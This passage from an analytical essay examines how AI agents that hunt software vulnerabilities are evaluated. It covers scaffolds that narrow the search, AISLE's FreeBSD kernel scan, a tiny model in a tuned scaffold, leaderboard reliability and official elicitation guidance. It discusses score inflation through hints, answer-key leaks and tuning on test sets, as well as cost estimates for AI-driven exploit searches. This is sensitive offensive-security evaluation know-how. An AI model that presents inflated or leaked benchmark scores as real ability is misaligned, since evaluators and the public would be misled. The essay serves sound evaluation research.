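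Three attempts are also too few to reliably detect a modest ability. An agent that finds a flaw in 20% of its runs would miss it three times in a row about half the time. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD made about a thousand runs, so a model that scores zero in this table could still succeed in a search of that size.

Another reason for the low scores is that each worker could report only one flaw. David and Gervais found that the models usually settled too early on a different plausible flaw in the right file. Some of these passed the automatic validator, but all of them were scored as failures, whether or not they were real. That is the right rule for measuring rediscovery, but an agent looking for new flaws would get credit for any real one. The study also included no fixed files, so it can't show how often the models would raise false alarms on sound code.

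AISLE's first test therefore overstated what small models could do alone, and David and Gervais's test may understate what stronger models could do in a longer search. Any report that quotes either result should also state how much help the models had and how many attempts they made.

### Can a scaffold narrow the search itself?

Fort's main reply to the criticism is that a well-designed scaffold would isolate the relevant code without human help. Anthropic's file ranking and AISLE's own system do some of this. If that works, giving a model the right function only simulates an earlier stage of the system.

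Semgrep measured how much narrowing helps by repeating its whole-file tests with only the flawed function. Naming the function proves nothing when it is the only code supplied, so the table counts the runs, out of eight, whose main finding also explained a substantial part of how the flaw works:

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
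| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | At least 7 |

Three of the four models went from almost complete failure to almost complete success. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD function as flawed in every run but missed this part of the explanation. The whole-file prompt also included an instruction to find "the vulnerability", which revealed that there was one.

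Vidoc Security, which sells a security product, tested whether an agent could narrow down where to look within a file. The model planned how to split the file, and a separate agent examined each piece. For the FreeBSD file, this produced 42 pieces, and the thirtieth was the flawed function. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after failing in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme would occur by chance only about one time in 165. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD one.

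This supports Fort's argument, at least within a file. However, a person still chose the file, and Vidoc Security didn't publish how many false alarms the agents raised on the other pieces. It reports that each file cost under $30. If cost grows with the amount of code, searching the entire FreeBSD kernel the same way would cost up to about $136,000, so a practical search would probably need a cheaper first pass.

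### A scan of the whole kernel

AISLE tried such a pass a week after its first test. Its scanner, nano-analyzer, sends every file through three stages. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, a second request asks for flaws, and each finding then goes through several rounds of sceptical review meant to reject it. The model can search the code for particular text, but it can't run anything.

AISLE first tried the scanner on the single FreeBSD file that contained the known flaw. Three of the six models had also taken the earlier test with the isolated function:

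| Model | Function: flawed | Function: fixed | File with scanner: flawed | File with scanner: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 9/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 | 8/9 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms, and each method was right in 14 of 18 runs. Matching the earlier total on a file almost 30 times as long is an improvement. But a run on the fixed file counted as correct if it didn't report this flaw, so the 8/9 score doesn't account for false alarms elsewhere in the file.

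AISLE also tested the scanner on flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL. The models reliably detected only a handful, and Fort reports detailed results for the one they detected most reliably. He writes that the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's more complex findings. The subtle OpenBSD flaw isn't among the known flaws in the published results.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series. The scan took ten hours, and all of the company's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. AISLE sorted them by confidence, and people reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Fort writes that "a number" of these were real but gives no exact count, so readers can't calculate the precision. Nobody knows how many real flaws were lower on the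 list.

Two of the reported bugs were in the same file as the flagship flaw. Rick Macklem, who maintains FreeBSD's network file system, agreed to commit a fix for the first but doubted that it had caused a serious problem. FreeBSD had already corrected the same mistake in another copy of the code in 2017, after a conventional analysis tool flagged it. Macklem planned to look at the second bug later and told Fort he thought it was also unlikely to cause serious trouble (Macklem, 2026, *Re*). AISLE's post labels both bugs "confirmed", although Fort himself told Macklem that the second would have limited practical impact.

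A third finding, potentially more important, is a memory error that had apparently been in the networking code for 26 years. AISLE demonstrated it with a crash detector, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity when Fort wrote about it. This is better evidence than any of the rediscoveries because nobody could have hinted at a flaw that nobody knew existed.

The scanner had some general help, though. AISLE's *Nano-analyzer* page says that the prompts and examples are heavily tuned to memory errors in C and C++, the type of flaw in the FreeBSD showcase, and warns of false positives and missed flaws. These prompts and examples would be useful on any C program, so they are legitimate elicitation, but they wouldn't help find a login flaw that lets in unauthorized users.

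An independent test shows how much work is left for people. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flagship flaw, using two open models. Neither run reported the flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived review. The trainer read all 30 and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the flagship flaw. GPT-OSS-20b left 21 findings, with similar results.

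Gemma detected the known flaw in all 17 repeat scans, and GPT-OSS-20b accepted it in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. The first misses were therefore partly bad luck, but the tester knew which file and which finding to rerun. Someone who didn't know would have to rerun everything, and every repeat would add more false alarms.

Adding a filter that checked whether an attacker could reach the flawed code cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. When the trainer gave the filter the flagship finding, the filter kept it in all five runs. This supports Fort's view that a better system can make up for a weaker model, but the filter was developed on the same files, and its false-alarm rate on other code is unknown.

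AISLE has since had more success with FreeBSD. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* lists three vulnerabilities that FreeBSD fixed in April 2026 and credited to Joshua Rogers, an AISLE researcher using the company's AI system. Fort doesn't describe that system as nano-analyzer or separate Rogers's contribution from the software's. The vulnerabilities are real, and finding them required no hint from Anthropic, but they aren't evidence that a small model in a simple scaffold would find them.

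A direct test of Fort's reply would scan the entire kernel as it was before the March 2026 fix, using a frozen scanner and limiting human review to 40 findings. Ten repeats would show how often the flagship flaw was among the 40. AISLE's published scans don't include this test. Fort argues that the scanner would perform the same on any directory containing the flawed file, because it examines each file separately. That is reasonable for detection, but the flaw would also have to outrank hundreds of other findings before anyone looked at it.

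## Where legitimate elicitation ends and overfitting begins

Prompts, tools, repeated runs and tuning can inflate a score, but competent users also use them to get good work out of a model. Testers who avoided them would underestimate what AI systems can do. Which techniques are acceptable depends partly on what testers want to find out, and they disagree about what that should be.

### Upper bounds, equal conditions and whole systems

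Risk assessors want to know the most a model could do for a skilled user. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models "at the upper limit of their abilities", so researchers following its protocol fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. Risk assessors favour strong scaffolds and large budgets because they consider missing a dangerous ability worse than spending too much on a test.

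Even a well-funded test doesn't produce an upper bound. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a developer's test shows only what the developer's prompts, scaffold and budget drew out. Someone with a better scaffold may get more, so the score is a lower bound. If the developer tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the agent might do worse on other software, so the score isn't a lower bound there.

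The upper limit also depends on the attacker. The Institute says malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject expertise and computing resources.

People who compare models, such as buyers and leaderboard organisers, usually want to test every model under the same fixed conditions. Official evaluators from nine countries and the EU say in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) that testers should always score outputs in the same way, but may vary prompts and settings between models if the goal is to learn what each can do. A prompt that suits a model badly "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately".

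Using the same prompt for every model may happen to favour one of them, and tuning a separate prompt for each may favour whichever model the testers worked on longest. One compromise is to give each model the same amount of tuning, such as 50 rounds on the same development tasks.

A third group, including Riegler and colleagues, argues that the ability belongs to the whole system of model, scaffold and test procedure. On this view, crediting a score to the model alone is misleading even if every condition was equal.

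### A small model in a strong scaffold

Riegler and colleagues tested this with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws of different types in it. Several copies of the model searched for the flaws using a scaffold that included text patterns for suspicious code, hand-made inputs likely to cause crashes, and the memory-error detector AddressSanitizer. In a second configuration, the researchers switched off the patterns and hand-made inputs, so the model had to come up with its own.

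| Configuration | Flaws found, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold, 3 copies of the model | 6 |
| Full scaffold, 5 copies | 8 |
| Full scaffold, 7 copies | 9 |
| Without the hand-made parts, 7 copies, counting flawed lines the model cited | 2 |
| Without the hand-made parts, 7 copies, counting only crashes | 0 |

A headline crediting a tiny model with all nine flaws would be badly misleading. Without the hand-made parts, the model's test inputs included placeholder text and cut-off commands. Even with the full scaffold, the only flaw credited to the model was a hardcoded password that an ordinary text search had also found. The scaffold might therefore have found all nine without the model, and running it alone would settle this.

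The perfect score of 9 out of 9 is also weak evidence about the scaffold. The researchers developed it over five versions against these same nine flaws, and it found the last one, an integer overflow, only after they added a search for that particular pattern. They acknowledge that this tuning largely explains the score, but argue that it doesn't largely explain the gap between the two configurations, because tuning the scaffold can't help the model when it works without it.

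Tuning the scaffold doesn't change the zero flaws the model found alone, but it does raise the nine found with the scaffold, so it widens the gap. If the same scaffold found four of nine flaws in a new program and the model alone still found none, the gap would be four flaws rather than nine.

The figures are also point estimates, and results vary a lot between runs. Riegler and colleagues say that the same configuration may correctly cite none of the flaws in one run and four in another, so the reported two could easily have been different. An early version of their software also got a false score of 100% because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the test program. They removed this leak, but it shows how easily a combined score can hide a mistake in the test.

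The experiment used a single model, so it can't show whether a larger one would have succeeded without the scaffold. The researchers say they don't claim that systems matter more than models. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, with one run per target, only the newest model achieved complete takeovers, so the model matters too.

Riegler and colleagues cite stronger evidence from AgentFlow, another team's system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, pass rates ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds using the same model. Teams choose what to submit to a public ranking, so typical users may see a different range, but a fourfold difference is large enough to matter.

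The distinction also matters outside research. In June 2026, a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a technique that essentially consisted of asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the models' safeguards. Much of the dispute was about how much the technique added to what people could already do with other models, and there was no agreed way to measure this.

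### Ranking models and ranking systems

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well agent leaderboards support different kinds of claims. They analysed 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For each benchmark they estimated a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked.

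Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models themselves, from the same data, had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. A scaffold that suits one model better than another is a real advantage for a buyer choosing a complete system, but a source of error for someone comparing models.

For models, the formula is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

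M is the variance in the models' lasting ability, T is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but leaves S/s unchanged.

Suppose M, T and S are all 2, and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.65, and even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Using 12 tasks and eight scaffolds takes slightly fewer runs and gives a reliability of 0.82. Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Unlimited extra tasks would improve model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, the increase would be only from 0.148 to 0.153.

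Their advice depends on the purpose:

- Someone choosing a system to deploy should rank model and scaffold together.
- Someone comparing models should test each of them in several scaffolds and report how much the ranking changes.
- Someone who wants to know which models are good at many kinds of agent work should spread the budget over several benchmarks. Using all nine instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.
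- Someone who needs the score itself, for example to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, should estimate the reliability of scores separately, because it was substantially lower than that of rankings on every benchmark.

The last point is awkward for risk evaluators, who often rely on thresholds.

These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On the web-browsing benchmark, the estimated agreement between two different scaffolds on the order of the models was 0.151, but the plausible range ran from almost zero to 0.58. None of the nine benchmarks tests vulnerability discovery, although several involve writing code.

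High reliability also doesn't rule out overfitting. The method treats a benchmark's tasks as a sample of similar tasks, but if a team has tuned its scaffold on them, those tasks are no longer representative for that system. The system's high rank would be repeatable on the leaderboard but could disappear on new software.

### What the official guidance asks for

The network's document gives the most specific rules on separating tuning from testing. It says that tuning on the data used for the final score is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation", and it recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

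| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of items | Adjusting prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of items | The final score only |

The rule is that evaluators "should not look at the evaluation set during tuning." They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final one. Another recommended practice is preregistration, which here means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before gaining access to the model.

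The percentages work poorly for small security benchmarks. On Cybench's 40 puzzles, they leave 8 to 12 puzzles for the final score. About one time in three, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score at most 30% or at least 70% on ten puzzles. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more, but it doesn't set a minimum size for the evaluation set.

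On leakage, the network warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than it would on unseen tasks. It recommends keeping questions or answers private and blocking internet access where the task doesn't need it. NIST's *FAQs* describe a stricter testing programme, in which NIST keeps the test data in its own closed environment. The programme's first three subjects are quantum dots, genomics and video, so it doesn't yet help assess security claims.

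Tuning and evaluation sets can be too similar even when they share no items. If they contain different flaws from the same program, what developers learn about that program during tuning will also help in the evaluation. Splitting a security benchmark by program rather than by flaw avoids this. In its protocol summary, the UK institute addresses the general problem by telling researchers to avoid data leakage and deal properly with differences between tuning and test data. It also asks its staff to report negative results as well as positive ones, which addresses the problem of missing configurations, at least inside the institute.

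NIST's AI 800-2 is broader but unfinished. NIST published the first public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, and the network's July document still cites that draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft lists comparability, realism, cost control and performance optimisation (its term for elicitation) as principles for designing a test. The draft also notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", so it allows both upper bounds and equal conditions.

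The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to go further on repeated runs. They ran 14 models five times on each task and found that the same agent often gets different results from one run to the next. They recommend that testers not present a single run as proof of a reliable ability.

One important gap in the guidance for vulnerability research is that the network's document leaves tests of agents out of its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Most vulnerability-finding systems are agents. NIST's draft does cover tests of agents.

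When something goes wrong in the final test, the network tells evaluators to read transcripts of the failed runs and correct the problems in later versions of the test. But if those transcripts come from the evaluation set, that set has become a tuning set, and the document sets no limit on how often evaluators can reuse it.

In 2024, evaluators of dangerous abilities proposed a more lenient approach, which they described as informed guesswork. Even during the final test, testers may repair trivial failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, because any serious attacker would fix them too. They may not repair failures that reflect a real limit of the model. This suits someone looking for an upper bound on a model's ability, but a company could use the same freedom to repair only its own agent's failures. Publishing the scores from before and after the repairs would let readers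 see how much the repairs changed the result.

### A working criterion

All three views are compatible with one rule, which applies the earlier definition of overstatement to elicitation. Elicitation is legitimate when the whole procedure, frozen and with its budget stated, does as well on targets that were not used to build it as on those that were.

The "whole procedure" includes human work as well as the software and its settings. If a security expert picked the files for the agent to read, an expert must do the same on the new targets, within a stated number of hours. The network warns that different providers may offer the same model with materially different abilities, so a frozen procedure should name the provider as well as the model version.

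Testers should run both the original and the tuned scaffold on new targets, since a lower score for the tuned agent may only mean that the new targets are harder. Suppose tuning raises an agent's score from 30% to 60% on its development targets, and the tuned agent scores 50% on new ones. If the original scaffold scores 20% on the new targets, the full 30-point gain has carried over, and the drop from 60% to 50% is due to harder targets. If the original scaffold scores 35%, only half the gain has carried over.

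Comparing the two scores also has to allow for chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%, testers need nearly 400 tasks in each set, far more than most security benchmarks contain. A small test can reveal severe overfitting but can't show that there is none. The practical solution is for the team to report the score on the new targets as its headline result. It then doesn't have to prove that the two scores are equal, because it makes no claim based on the development score.

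A procedure can meet the criterion without showing that the model has much skill. Fuzzing meets it, and the small model's scaffold might too if its patterns worked on other C programs. Meeting the criterion shows that the whole system's result carries over to new targets. Running the same scaffold with a weaker model, or with none, shows how much of the result comes from the model. The new targets must also resemble the software that the claim covers, because held-out puzzles from one benchmark can share a shortcut that real programs lack.

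The criterion can't detect underelicitation either, because a poor scaffold may do equally badly on old and new targets. Risk evaluators need a separate check, such as asking another team to try to beat the score.

### Unlimited tuning on one target

An attacker targeting one product has no reason to care about overfitting. They can work for months, rewriting prompts, building special tools and reading every failed transcript, and the attack succeeds if the exploit eventually works. The criterion therefore seems to rule out the behaviour that defenders worry about most.

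The conflict disappears once the claims are separated. Suppose a team tries to break into one model of router, testing 300 configurations with ten runs each at $20 a run. The last configuration succeeds in nine of its ten runs.

| Claim | Is it supported? |
|---|---|
| This router can be broken | Yes, if the exploit works on an ordinary copy of the router |
| The final configuration breaks this router in about 90% of runs | Only if fresh runs of the frozen configuration agree |
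| Breaking this router costs about $22 | Only for someone who already has the final configuration; finding it cost $60,000 |
| The agent breaks 90% of routers | No, because the team tried only one |

The first claim is an existence claim, so the 299 earlier configurations affect its cost but not its truth. AgentFlow is a real example. According to Riegler and colleagues, it spent seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors adjusting its scaffold for a web browser, using the browser's crashes and records of which code had run as feedback. It found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities. The browser's developer confirmed all ten, two of which were critical sandbox escapes. The result matters because so many people use the browser, but it doesn't give a success rate for other programs.

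A team can still measure a success rate for this kind of attacker by treating the tuning as part of the frozen procedure. It would test 20 new routers, starting from the original scaffold each time and spending up to $60,000 on tuning for each router. If it breaks 12, it can claim a 60% success rate with a limit of $60,000 per router. The test would cost up to $1.2 million, so a team would probably choose a lower limit and state it.

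The tuning must rely only on signals that an attacker would have. A crash or a stolen file on a private copy of the router is such a signal. If the testers know where the flaw is and keep adjusting the agent until its report matches the known flaw, the agent has relied on their knowledge, and even the claim that it found the flaw by itself is false.

### Five cases

In each case below, a team wants to claim that its agent finds a flaw in half of a set of 40 programs.

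Suppose the team gets there by raising the number of runs per program from one to 20 and keeping only inputs that crash the program. This is brute force but legitimate, because the crash detector works just as well on a new program and anyone can pay for the extra runs. The team has to report that it used 20 runs per program, and it should also say that it is counting memory errors rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

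Suppose the agent writes 20 reports per program, and the team counts a program as solved if any of them matches the answer key. The team can honestly publish the result as a pass@20 score, or as an upper limit on what better checking could achieve. If half of the programs count as solved, the team still can't claim that the agent finds the flaw in half of them unless the agent also picks out the correct report, because new software comes without an answer key.

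A third team extends its terminal tool's time limit after failures on development tasks. This fix should help on other programs too, but developers sometimes misjudge which fixes are general. For example, an instruction to spend less time checking each step may help an agent that keeps running out of budget but hurt it on programs where careful checking matters. Even if the longer limit seems like an obvious fix, the team should run the agent with and without it on held-out programs and report the held-out score.

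A fourth team solves 18 of the 40 programs in its final test. It then reads the transcript of one failure, adds a prompt rule about that kind of mistake, and solves 20 on the second attempt. The rule may help on any program, but the team's held-out score is still the 45% from before it read the transcript, not the 50% from after. Dropping the program it read about wouldn't fix the second score, because that removes a known failure from the total. The team can keep the rule in its product, but has to measure its effect on programs it hasn't seen.

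The last team gives the agent the name of the function that contains each flaw. Nobody could supply that name for new software, so the result supports only the claim that the agent recognises a flaw when shown the right function. Even that claim holds only if the team also tests the repaired versions. If a program selects the suspicious functions instead, the whole system can run on new software, and the program's costs, missed functions and false alarms count towards the result.
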